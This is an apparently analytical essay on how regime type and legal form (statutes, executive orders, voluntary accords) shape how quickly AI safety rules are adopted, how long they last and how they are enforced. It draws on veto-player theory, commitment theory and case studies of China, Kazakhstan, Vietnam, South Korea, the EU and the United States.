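# How regime type shapes the durability and enforcement of AI safety rules

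## Regime types, legal instruments and AI safety rules

AI safety rules are the laws, regulations, orders and agreements through which governments try to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Until the end of 2022, most official work on AI consisted of national strategies and non-binding principles. Governments began to write binding rules after generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) spread widely. Those rules differ in what they require and in what keeps them in force. Some depend on executive sponsorship, meaning the continuing support of a leader, a ruling party or a ministry, while others rest on a law that a legislature passed.

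This difference in legal basis may affect how quickly a rule appears, how long it lasts and whether officials apply it to everyone alike. It matches the difference between autocracy and democracy only partly at best, because elected presidents often govern by decree and autocrats often pass statutes.

### Four regime types

Regime type means the kind of political system a country has, judged by how its rulers come to power and what constrains them. One established classification, Regimes of the World, uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* gives a plain-language introduction to it. The scheme has four categories, which Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, define as follows:

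- In a closed autocracy, the chief executive faces no election, or faces one without real competition.
- In an electoral autocracy, several parties contest elections for the chief executive, but irregularities or limits on parties and speech keep rulers from having to answer to voters.
- In an electoral democracy, multiparty elections are free and fair, and citizens have enough freedom of association and expression to make them meaningful.
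- A liberal democracy has all of that, plus effective oversight of the executive by legislature and courts, protection of individual liberties, and the rule of law.

The scheme measures practice, so a constitutional promise of elections is not enough by itself. Country experts score each institution, and a statistical model combines their scores. To count as a democracy, a country must score above 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 on each of two measures, multiparty elections and free and fair elections. It must also exceed 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index, which combines 41 indicators and runs from 0 to 1. A liberal democracy must also exceed 0.8 on an index of liberal institutions and 3 on indicators of access to justice and transparent law enforcement.

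*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) rates China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as closed autocracies and Kazakhstan as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025. It rates the United States as an electoral democracy, after the country lost its liberal democracy status for the first time in over 50 years. The US score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in one year. V-Dem does not score the European Union itself, but 17 of the 27 member states are liberal democracies, nine are electoral democracies and one, Hungary, is an electoral autocracy, so it is fair to treat the EU as democratic.

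Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, in a commentary printed with the same report, call the cut-off points between regime categories arbitrary and warn that countries in different categories may be quite similar. The American rating, for example, carries a plus sign, which means that the country could also belong one category higher. A more important problem for the study of rules is that transparent law enforcement is part of the test for a liberal democracy. A finding that liberal democracies enforce their laws more predictably is therefore partly true by definition, and conclusions about AI rules need evidence of how those rules are enforced.

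### Legal instruments, from hardest to easiest to undo

A legal instrument is the form a rule takes. Some instruments are harder to undo than others, and this ranking is clearest in American and European law.

A statute is the hardest legal instrument to undo or change. To repeal or amend one, a legislature has to pass another, and every veto player (a person or body whose agreement the change needs) gets a chance to refuse. To postpone and simplify parts of the EU's AI Act, a general law on AI with fines for breaches, the European Commission had to propose an amending law, which it did in November 2025. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, the Council of member states and the European Parliament each adopted a position in March 2026. Both put back some duties that the Commission had wanted to relax, and both added a ban on AI-generated intimate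 images of people who had not consented. American presidents cannot repeal statutes alone either. President Trump objected to "onerous" state laws on AI but could not cancel them, so in December 2025 he ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them.

The next instrument is the agency regulation, a rule with the force of law that a government body writes under powers from the legislature. In the United States, an agency generally has to follow the same steps to remove a regulation as to make one (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*). It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and gives reasons that a court can review. Courts have typically held that postponing a regulation's effective date also requires those steps, which makes it difficult to undermine a regulation by delaying it. However, an agency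 can claim "good cause" to skip the comments, and it can usually withdraw a finished rule that the government has not yet published.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a report for the US Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it draws on a power that the Constitution or Congress gives the president. President Kennedy set out the usual drafting procedure in a 1962 executive order, but presidents have issued significant orders without following it. Any later president can generally revoke an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of a policy on which George W. Bush revoked a Clinton order in February 2001 and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009. The nearest equivalent in a monarchy is the royal decree, although a decree can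 rank as high as any other law where there is no elected legislature.

Guidelines rank below these. They set out what a ministry would like companies to do, and the ministry can rewrite them at will. Voluntary agreements are the easiest to undo, since a company can usually leave without legal penalty. Governments combine these instruments. On 29 September 2026, for example, the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

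How much a legal instrument demands is separate from how hard it is to undo. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a comparison of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, counts President Biden's 2023 executive order as binding because it required developers of advanced AI systems to report the computing power they used in training. President Trump's June 2026 executive order is the same kind of instrument but demands much less. Under it, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

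### Two separate axes

Regime type and legal instrument vary independently, and AI rules exist in all four combinations.

| | Statute | Executive instrument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Democracy** | The EU's AI Act | US executive orders on AI |
| **Autocracy** | Kazakhstan's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Measures of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |

The table sorts rules rather than countries because one country can have entries in both columns. California's SB 53, for instance, is a statute that places risk-mitigation duties on large AI developers. China's best-known AI rules come from the CAC, its internet regulator, often jointly with other departments. But an amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, put AI into a national statute for the first time.

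Kazakhstan has the least familiar combination of regime type and legal instrument. Its parliament adopted the law *On Artificial Intelligence* on 29 October 2025 and the president signed it on 17 November, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law*. It entered into force on 18 January 2026 (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, 2026). The text looks familiar to a European reader. It sorts AI systems into three risk classes, requires owners to manage risks throughout a system's life, and bans some uses, including manipulative techniques that impair a person's ability to make informed decisions. But the supervisor is a central executive body that forms policy based on directions the president sets.

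That last detail shows where the ranking of instruments fails. A statute is hard to undo because somebody outside the executive can refuse to repeal it. If the ruler in practice controls the legislature, nobody can refuse, and a statute may be little more durable than a decree. Kazakhstan's statute has been in force for less than a year, so nobody can know yet whether it is more durable than a decree.

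Still, the table helps check explanations. If a Chinese measure outlasts an American order, for example, the instrument alone cannot explain the difference, because both are in the same column. Each cell has too few cases for a statistical test, so the table can only guide reasoning.

### Decisiveness, durability and enforcement

A rule can do well in one respect and badly in another, so it helps to measure three outcomes separately.

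Decisiveness is how quickly a government turns an intention into a binding duty. It can be measured as the time between the first official proposal and the date the duty applies. Laws often take effect in stages, so the measurement has to specify which duty it covers. The AI Act's bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, with enforcement of those duties starting a year later. A voluntary scheme is not decisive by this measure, however quickly a government announces it, because it creates no binding duty.

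Durability is how long a rule stays in force with its main obligations intact. Researchers can measure it by listing those obligations and recording when each took effect and when it stopped being binding. Biden's order had low durability because President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

The words "with its main obligations intact" account for dilution, the weakening of a rule without repeal. A government can dilute a rule by delaying it, granting exemptions, underfunding the regulator or not enforcing it. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the AI Act would move the requirements for one group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Commission said the technical standards companies need were running late. That may well be a good reason for the delay, but a count of repeals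 would still miss the change.

Enforcement is what officials do when somebody breaks a rule. Researchers can assess it by how many investigations and penalties follow known violations, and by whether officials treat similar violators alike regardless of size, ownership or political connections. Enforcement is selective when officials treat similar violators differently for reasons outside the rule. Measuring it is difficult because nobody can count undetected violations, and a regulator with few cases may be lax or may oversee a compliant industry.

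Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability processes that lack meaningful enforcement. They traced six AI systems, including surveillance and predictive-policing tools, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as regulatory gaps and weak human oversight, under both democratic and autocratic governments, though in different combinations. Six hand-picked cases cannot show how common these features are in each kind of regime, but they do show that a democratic constitution doesn't guarantee working safeguards.

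### Frontier-risk rules and content rules

For comparing governments, an AI safety rule is any government measure that requires or asks developers or operators of AI systems to do something in order to prevent harm. This includes voluntary accords but not AI industrial strategies or research funding. It seems better to include voluntary arrangements because they make up much of what the American government now does about frontier models. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* includes only binding instruments, on the ground that people who mistake non-binding rules for binding ones will believe they have protection that they lack. That concern is sound, so it also seems better to say each time whether a rule is binding.

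The word "safety" also causes confusion because it covers two rather different aims. Frontier-risk rules address severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Biden's reporting duty was of this kind, as are the pre-release reviews of June 2026, SB 53, and the safety and security part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Content rules deal with what AI systems show people and how they treat customers, including illegal or misleading output, labels on synthetic media, manipulation and fraud.

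Much regulation in China and the Gulf monarchies belongs to the content group. The CAC's core measures cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and public generative AI services. Further measures, from September 2025, require both visible and embedded labels on AI-generated material. But Chinese guidelines of April 2026 go beyond content and call for expert review of high-risk AI work, including systems that make autonomous decisions in safety-critical areas. Kazakhstan's law is harder to place. Its high-risk class covers systems whose disruption or shutdown could cause an emergency, which is a test for critical infrastructure. A model that works perfectly but helps someone attack a power grid would not obviously meet that test.

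An autocratic government has its own reasons to control information, and those reasons persist when attention moves on, so it may keep content rules in force for decades without caring much about severe risks from frontier models. Long-lived Chinese content rules are therefore weak evidence about how long a Chinese frontier-risk rule would last, especially one that slowed the country's leading companies.

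### Decisive or brittle

Some argue that executive backing makes rules decisive, because a leader who wants a rule needs few other people's consent, can act while the danger is fresh, and can make ministries cooperate. Others argue that it makes rules brittle, because a single signature can cancel them and companies that expect a reversal have little reason to spend money on compliance. Political scientists would say that such a leader struggles to make a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would harm whoever made it. Richards partly supports both views, describing executive orders as potentially "flexible and powerful" but also "impermanent".

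The claims are compatible, since a rule can be adopted quickly and still be short-lived. The disagreement is over which effect matters more. That depends partly on two things that can be checked, namely how much protection statutes still provide after governments have delayed and amended them, and how often leaders lose office or change their minds. The American and Chinese records are hard to compare on the second point, because Biden's order was revoked when the presidency changed hands, whereas the leader under whom the CAC issued its core measures in 2022 and 2023 is still in power.

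## Why one decision-maker can act quickly but finds it hard to commit

The arguments for and against executive backing both start from the fact that few people have to agree to a decision. Political economists worked out the consequences by studying royal debt, telephone companies and public spending, long before any government regulated AI. Their theory explains how far policy can move when someone wants to change it, and how companies and investors behave when they expect it to change.

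### How veto players hold a policy in place

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) compares political systems by their capacity to change policy. In its model, each veto player has an ideal point, the policy that player would most like, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. The status quo changes only if all the veto players prefer the same alternative to it. The more such alternatives there are, the easier change becomes.

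Suppose that AI safety policy can take any value from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a very strict rule), and that one ruler decides alone. If he prefers 8, he moves policy straight from 0 to 8. If he later decides that 5 is enough, he moves it to 5. A successor who prefers 2 moves it to 2. The country gets a strict rule quickly but keeps it only as long as the person in charge wants one.

Suppose there are two veto players, perhaps a president and a legislature, with ideal points at 3 and 6. If the existing policy is 4, it cannot change, because the player at 3 would reject any stricter rule and the player at 6 would reject any looser one. The same is true of every policy from 3 to 6. Outside that range, both want to move policy in the same direction, and the result depends on which of them makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

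| Existing policy | Policies that both prefer | Result if the player at 3 proposes | Result if the player at 6 proposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Between 0 and 6 | 3 | Just under 6 |
| 2 | Between 2 and 4 | 3 | Just under 4 |
| 4 | None | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | Between 4 and 8 | Just over 4 | 6 |

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, argues that the legislature usually makes the proposals in presidential systems and the government usually makes them in parliamentary ones, roughly the opposite of what the names suggest.

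The table implies that a weak safety rule can block a strong one, at least in this model. The player at 6 can get a rule of almost 6 if there is no rule to begin with, but only about 4 if there is a weak rule at 2, because the player at 3 is fairly content with that rule.

Veto players can block a new rule as easily as they can block the repeal of an existing one. If one of the two had an ideal point of 0, policy would stay at 0 however much the other wanted to act. This is why Tsebelis doesn't treat stability as good in itself. He thinks decisiveness is better when the status quo is bad or an outside shock has upset a good one, and commitment is better when the status quo is worth keeping. Someone worried about severe harm from AI would want few veto players until a good rule passes and many afterwards, but constitutions rarely allow for that change.

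A country can have fewer veto players than official bodies. In the example, adding a third player at 5 would make no difference, because a player there would accept any change that the players at 3 and 6 both accept. Tsebelis says that the other two "absorb" such a player. A ruler likewise absorbs a legislature that always shares his ideal point, as Kazakhstan's may do. Some parliamentary democracies also have only one veto player, because a disciplined party governs alone.

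Elections can also undo the protection. If the player at 3 is replaced by someone at 1, a policy of 4 is safe, and the range of policies that nobody can change widens to between 1 and 6. If the newcomer is at 8, the players at 6 and 8 both want something stricter than 4 and will get it, because veto players prevent only changes that at least one of them dislikes.

A government can also change its number of veto players without changing its regime type. Until 1987, the member states of what is now the EU made most Council decisions unanimously, so each government had a veto. The Single European Act of that year introduced qualified majority voting, which requires more than half of the votes but not all of them. Hundreds of laws followed, and Tsebelis credits the change with completing the single market within five years.

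### How much one legislature adds

Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, turned the theory into an index of political constraints that covers up to 157 countries. An executive whom nobody can check scores 0, and a score of 1 would mean that no change is possible.

Henisz scores a country that has an executive and one independent legislature by placing the executive, the legislature and the status quo at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 on a line of length 1, in all six possible orders. In two of the orders the status quo is in the middle, so the executive and legislature cannot agree on any change and the constraint is 1. In the other four the status quo comes first or last, and half of the line consists of policies that both prefer to it, so the constraint is 1/2. The country's score is the average, (1 + 1 + 4 × 1/2) / 6, or 2/3.

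Adding a first independent legislature raises the score by 2/3, and all further veto players together can add at most 1/3. Henisz assumes that every position on the line is equally likely, though he calls this unrealistic. He also corrects for party control, so the score falls back to 0 if the executive's party holds every seat in the legislature.

Henisz also concedes that checks and balances can lock in bad policy, and cites German labour-market reform and Brazilian fiscal reform as cases. He assumes that the benefits outweigh this harm on average. That assumption is harder to justify for AI than for property rights, because a rule about a fast-changing technology may need frequent revision.

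### Why an unconstrained ruler's promises are worth less

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) uses English public finance to explain why an unconstrained ruler struggles to commit credibly. The Stuart kings could issue new rules by proclamation, without Parliament, and they dismissed judges who ruled against them. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and did not repay the loan until 1628. By the 1630s it could not borrow in London or abroad.

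North and Weingast describe two ways for a ruler to make his promises credible. He can earn a reputation for keeping them, or he can accept institutions that stop him from breaking them. Reputation is enough while the ruler cares about being able to borrow again. It tends to fail when his survival is at stake, typically in a war, because he then values money now more than future credit.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and Parliament represented the wealthy people who made them. The king could also no longer dismiss judges at will. William III could borrow far more than the Stuarts largely because of these limits on his power. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and over the following decades the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent to 3 percent.

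Historians dispute the explanation more than the figures. Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a critical change but deny that it mattered because it solved a commitment problem. In their account, power had shifted in practice, and new formal rules did not cause the change. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reports the further objections that the main reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates did not improve sharply afterwards. He defends a version of the original thesis based on different constitutional reforms. If Pincus and Robinson are right, the strength of an AI statute depends on the strength of the people who would defend it, not on its text.

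The English case also differs from safety rules in a way that its critics don't discuss. Lenders wanted the Crown to keep its promise and had seats in Parliament from which to insist on it. A safety rule mainly protects the general public, whose members each have little at stake, while the companies it binds may gain a great deal from repeal. The rule then needs another defender, such as a regulator, a court, a campaign group, or a company that has already paid to comply and wants its rivals to pay as well.

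The regulatory version of the theory comes from work on telephone companies, which must build networks long before they earn the money back. A government that can change the rules afterwards can take much of the network's value. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared privatised telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many different regulatory procedures can work well enough if something restrains officials from acting arbitrarily. Companies do not make long-term investments without regulatory commitment, and a government may need inflexible rules to achieve it.

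Inflexibility is a serious drawback in a regulator of AI. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, a World Bank study comparing five countries, finds that every system of utility regulation has to trade stable rules against the ability to adapt. Some countries have institutions strong enough that regulators can have wide discretion without frightening investors. Governments also delegate to independent regulators to keep rules adaptable while reassuring investors, although formal independence does not guarantee independence in practice.

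Veto-player theory leaves out selective enforcement. The Stuart Crown sold "dispensations", which allowed particular people to ignore a law, and it threatened others with regulations that nobody had enforced for years. A legislature can refuse to repeal a rule, but it usually can't make officials apply it, or apply it to everyone.

### A company's decision to comply

A company facing a new safety rule has to decide whether to pay for compliance when the rule may not last. Suppose compliance costs 10, paid once. Each year the rule is in force, there is a chance q that officials catch and fine a company 4 for ignoring it. After each year, there is a chance r that the government repeals the rule for good.

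By complying, the company avoids an expected penalty of 4q in the first year, 4q(1 − r) in the second, 4q(1 − r)² in the third, and so on. These add up to 4q/r, the expected yearly penalty times the average number of years the rule lasts, 1/r. A company that cares only about money complies if 4q/r is greater than 10.

| Rule | r | q | Expected benefit, 4q/r | Does the company comply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
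| Durable and fully enforced | 0.1 | 1 | 40 | Yes |
| Short-lived and fully enforced | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | No |
| Durable and rarely enforced | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8 | No |
| Short-lived and rarely enforced | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | No |

Doubling the rule's expected life doubles the benefit, and so does doubling the chance of a fine. Because durability and enforcement multiply, a high level of one does little good when the other is close to zero. With these numbers, a rule fails even with perfect enforcement if its yearly chance of repeal is above 0.4. If that chance is 0.1, the rule fails when officials catch fewer than a quarter of violators each year.

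The two scores of 8 matter most for comparing governments. A leader's strictly enforced rules that last two years on average give this company the same incentive to comply as a legislature's law that lasts ten years but whose regulator catches one violator in five, and the company ignores both. A leader who can adopt a rule quickly may also be able to order officials to enforce it, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether executive sponsorship or legislation gets more compliance.

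The tie depends on treating a penalty in ten years as equal to one today. If the company values each year's money at 90 percent of the previous year's, the benefit of the short-lived, strict rule falls from 8 to about 7.3, while that of the durable, lax rule falls to about 4.2. The durable, strict rule, worth about 21, is still enough to persuade the company. Larger fines can make up for rare enforcement, since a penalty of 20 a year would bring the durable, lax rule back to 40 before discounting. But the company has to believe that officials would collect them.

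The form of the cost also matters. Suppose the company could instead comply for 1 a year and stop whenever it liked. The chance of repeal would then be irrelevant, and the company would comply in any year when the expected fine of 4q exceeded 1. A short-lived rule can therefore get companies to file reports or label images, which they can stop doing the day after repeal. It is less likely to get them to rebuild their security or redesign how they train models. Henisz similarly argues that unpredictable policy does the most harm to investments with large sunk costs that take years to pay back.

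### Commitment without a strong legislature

Defenders of executive-backed rules can reply that a ruling party, like a legislature, can bind a leader. Gehlbach and Keefer (2011) argue in *Investment without democracy* that this is possible when the party is institutionalised, meaning organised well enough for its members to act together if the leader turns on them. Because members could respond jointly, they expect the leader not to seize what they build, and so they invest. Gehlbach and Keefer illustrate the model with the Chinese Communist Party.

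A ruling party's promise not to expropriate its own insiders is a good answer to the claim that autocrats cannot commit at all. A promise to keep regulating AI companies is different, and insiders who own shares in those companies might be the first to want it broken. The same argument would support durable safety rules only if powerful people inside the party lost something when the rules were dropped.

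Long tenure can also substitute for law in making rules last. If a ruler has a 5 percent chance of leaving office in any year and never changes his mind, his rules will last 20 years on average, even if every successor repeals them. In a democracy that elects a president every four years, with an even chance each time that the other party wins and revokes its predecessor's orders, those orders last eight years on average. Henisz accepts the general point, naming stable autocracies with long time horizons and the rule of law as cases where a government can commit without being democratic.

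A single ruler may change his mind, and only his reputation holds him to a burdensome rule. North and Weingast's account of wartime kings suggests that reputation is likely to fail in war. A government that believed it was losing a race for military AI might be in a similar position. A decree's survival for fifteen years under one leader is also weak evidence that it will survive under the next.

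Democracies are not automatically good at commitment either. Henisz describes chronically unstable democracies, in which power alternates between parties with very different policies, as the mirror image of the stable autocracy. In Britain, however, a lack of formal veto players evidently did not deter telecommunications investors. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, found that investment jumped although the constitution gave companies no protection against government discretion and the country had little experience of regulating private utilities.

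### Cross-country evidence on volatile policy

The best-known cross-country studies measure economic growth and public spending, so they test the theory only indirectly for safety rules. In *Policy Volatility, Institutions, and Economic Growth*, Fatás and Mihov (2013) measured policy volatility in 93 countries as the variation in government consumption that national output could not explain. A government scores high if it often makes large spending changes unrelated to the business cycle. A one-standard-deviation increase in volatility lowered long-term growth by about 0.74 percent when they followed countries over time, and by more than one percentage point when they compared countries with each other.

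In an earlier paper, *The Case for Restricting Fiscal Policy Discretion*, Fatás and Mihov (2003) found that, across 91 countries, political constraints and other political variables largely explain which governments use fiscal policy prudently. This fits the veto-player account, though a government that keeps its spending steady may still repeal regulations erratically, or the reverse.

Changes of leader provide a more direct test. Growth affects who stays in power, so comparing growth before and after every change of leader would mislead. Coups, for instance, are less likely when the economy is growing well, according to *National Leadership and Economic Growth*. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked at leaders who died in office, since the timing of a death from illness or accident has little to do with the economy. They excluded 28 assassinated leaders and had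 adequate data for 57 of the remaining 77 (Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* gives the counts). They compared growth over three to seven years before and after each death. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the effects were strongest in autocracies with few constraints on the leader's power.

The line from 0 to 10 predicts this for a lone ruler and his successor. But the finding is less secure than its fame suggests. Easterly and Pennings estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found that leaders of non-democracies were no more likely than democratic ones to have a statistically significant effect. In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly accepts that growth varies more under autocracy but points out that it varies far more within a leader's time in office than between leaders. If so, much of the volatility under autocrats comes from something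 other than who is in charge. Fifty-seven deaths is also a small sample once divided by regime type.

The evidence that constraints reduce volatility is stronger than the evidence that they raise average performance. Henisz found that his index had a significant effect on growth, but Besley and Mueller (2017), in *Institutions, Volatility and Investment*, report that countries with strong constraints on the executive have steadier growth than countries with weak ones but about the same average growth. They argue that Dutch companies' foreign investments between 1983 and 2012 favoured countries with constrained governments because investors value steadiness for its own sake. A company deciding whether to build a compliance department has much the same reason to value steady rules.

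Veto players seem to matter less when a government has to respond to a sudden shock. Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti studied how countries recovered from forced currency devaluations. The breadth of the chief executive's accountability, roughly how wide a public the executive answers to, predicted recovery more reliably than the number of obstacles to changing policy. An AI accident would also be a shock, so counting veto players may not be enough to predict how well a government would handle one.

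The evidence most relevant to China comes from *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025), which compares economic growth in democracies, personalist autocracies (where power is concentrated in one person) and institutionalised autocracies (where a party, legislature or military constrains the leader). It covers up to 179 countries from 1960 to 2010 and repeats the analysis with eight classifications of autocracy and six measures of personal rule. Whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in the personalist ones, such as Mobutu's Zaire. Growth in institutionalised autocracies, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, was statistically indistinguishable from growth in democracies. This supports Gehlbach and Keefer's argument about parties, although Gehlbach co-wrote both papers. The data end two years before Xi Jinping became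 China's leader, so they cannot show whether the Chinese party still constrains its leader as it did then.

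## How quickly different governments have adopted binding AI rules

If a lone decision-maker can move policy faster than several veto players can, autocracies and executive orders should produce AI rules sooner than democratic legislatures. The table roughly tests this with six well-known rules. Its first count of months runs from when an official body publishes a draft or a legislature takes one up to when the rule enters into force. The second count starts on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

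| Rule | Regime and instrument | First official draft | In force | Months from draft | Months from ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's generative AI measures | Autocracy, executive | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 9 |
| Vietnam's AI law | Autocracy, statute | September 2025 | March 2026 | 5 | 39 |
| Kazakhstan's AI law | Autocracy, statute | May 2025 or earlier | January 2026 | At least 8 | 38 |
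| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Democracy, statute | Mid-2024 | January 2026 | About 20 | 38 |
| EU AI Act | Democracy, statute | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 | 20 |
| US executive order | Democracy, executive | None published | October 2023 | – | 11 |

The European and American dates come from *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), and the Vietnamese dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology opened consultation on Draft Law*. Kazakhstan's figure is a minimum because it starts at the lower house's first reading and leaves out the time spent writing the draft. The American order has no figure because the White House drafted it in private. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days from the signing to start requiring reports from AI developers, which was the first duty it placed on companies.

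The claim that autocracies adopt AI statutes faster holds up fairly well when time is counted from the draft. The two autocratic statutes took 5 and at least 8 months, and the two democratic ones took about 20 and 39. The type of legal instrument also seems to matter, since the American order and the Chinese measures both took effect within months. But with only four statutes, the two autocracies would be fastest one time in six even if regime type had no effect.

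### What changes with another starting point

Counting from ChatGPT's release reverses the order of the statutes. The EU's law was in force about a year and a half before Vietnam's or Kazakhstan's, largely because the EU had started work on it before ChatGPT existed. South Korea's law took effect four days after Kazakhstan's. By this count, the autocratic legislatures decided late to have a law but then wrote one quickly.

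Starting late also made the work easier. Vietnam's law took many of its concepts from the EU's, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. Kazakhstan's three risk classes are similar enough to the EU's to suggest that it borrowed too. The EU spent some of its 39 months on definitions and categories, which saved later governments time, so a comparison of speed that ignores this borrowing overstates the effect of autocracy.

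South Korea's ranking depends the most on the starting date. Members of an earlier National Assembly introduced AI bills from 2020, but those bills lapsed when that assembly's term ended in May 2024. Counted from 2020, the law took more than five years to take effect, longer than the EU's. The new assembly passed it in December 2024, about seven months after introducing its first AI bills, and the remaining 13 months were mostly a grace period for companies.

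The four months in China's case do not include preparation. Chun and colleagues describe Chinese AI rulemaking as an iterative process involving mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks. Much of the debate happens before a draft is made public, whereas in Brussels most of it happens afterwards. Officials drafting the 2023 measures could also build on earlier Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

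China has been much slower to pass a statute. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for a comprehensive AI law in 2023, and the country still doesn't have one. The government adopted its measures in four months but has spent more than three years on a law. Regime type cannot explain the difference, because both the regime and its leader stayed the same. Speed evidently depends on the type of rule even where no opposition party can block it, perhaps because ministries and companies can still disagree about a law that would bind them all.

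### Vietnam's law

Vietnam, a one-party state, is the strongest example of an autocracy passing an AI statute quickly. *Vietnam's draft AI Law* (Nguyen and Do, 2025) reports that in late August 2025 the government told the Ministry of Science and Technology to draft a law. The ministry published a draft on 29 September, and consultation lasted three weeks. The bill went to the National Assembly on 27 November, and deputies adopted it 13 days later. According to VietNamNet, 429 of the 434 deputies who took part voted for it. In Tsebelis's terms, the ruling party has absorbed the legislature as a veto player.

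The duties are substantial on paper. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's English translation, sets out how they work:

- Providers sort their own systems into low, medium or high risk before putting them into use, and notify the ministry of any that are medium or high.
- A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment (a check against the law's requirements) before anyone uses it. Its provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records and make human intervention possible.
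- Providers must mark AI-generated audio, images and video in a form that machines can read. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems in their work, must visibly label imitations of real people or events.
- When a serious incident happens, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities.
- If a high-risk system causes damage although everyone followed the rules, the deployer compensates the victim and may then seek repayment from the provider or developer.

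The law has no separate category for the most capable models. It treats general-purpose models as something the state should help build, so it does little to address frontier risk except where a particular use counts as high-risk.

Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology leads enforcement and answers to the government. It can order a provider to reclassify a system, and the competent authorities can suspend or recall one after an incident. VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* reports that the ministry is also setting up a national fund to develop AI, so the body that may have to stop a system is also responsible for promoting the industry.

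The September draft prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in public for law enforcement without special legal authorisation. It also prohibited large-scale biometric databases and emotion recognition at work and in education. The law adopted ten weeks later lists none of these among its prohibited acts. The limit on biometric identification would have directly restrained the police, and a three-week consultation gave outsiders little chance to defend it. The adopted law does prohibit falsified content capable of seriously harming national security or public order, a prohibition that a one-party state has obvious reasons to want.

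The timetable also changed. The draft would have entered into force on 1 January 2026 but delayed its prohibitions by 12 months and its high-risk duties by 18 (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The adopted law took effect two months later than the draft had proposed and applied to new systems immediately. Systems already in use got 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. A hospital's existing diagnostic tool therefore has until September 2027, about 23 months after the first draft.

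Even for new systems, the law came into force before officials had the means to apply it. The government issued its main implementing rules, Decree 142, on 30 April 2026, two months after the law took effect (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree*, 2026). The decree gives companies 72 hours to make a preliminary report of a serious incident, a looser deadline than in earlier drafts (MLex, *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines*, 2026). The official list of 46 high-risk systems took effect on 15 August (Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam, *Công bố danh mục 46 hệ thống AI rủi ro cao*, 2026), and the portal through which providers must notify the ministry opened on 28 August (Báo Chính phủ, *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2026). Vietnam took 11 months instead of five if the count runs until providers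 could file notices there.

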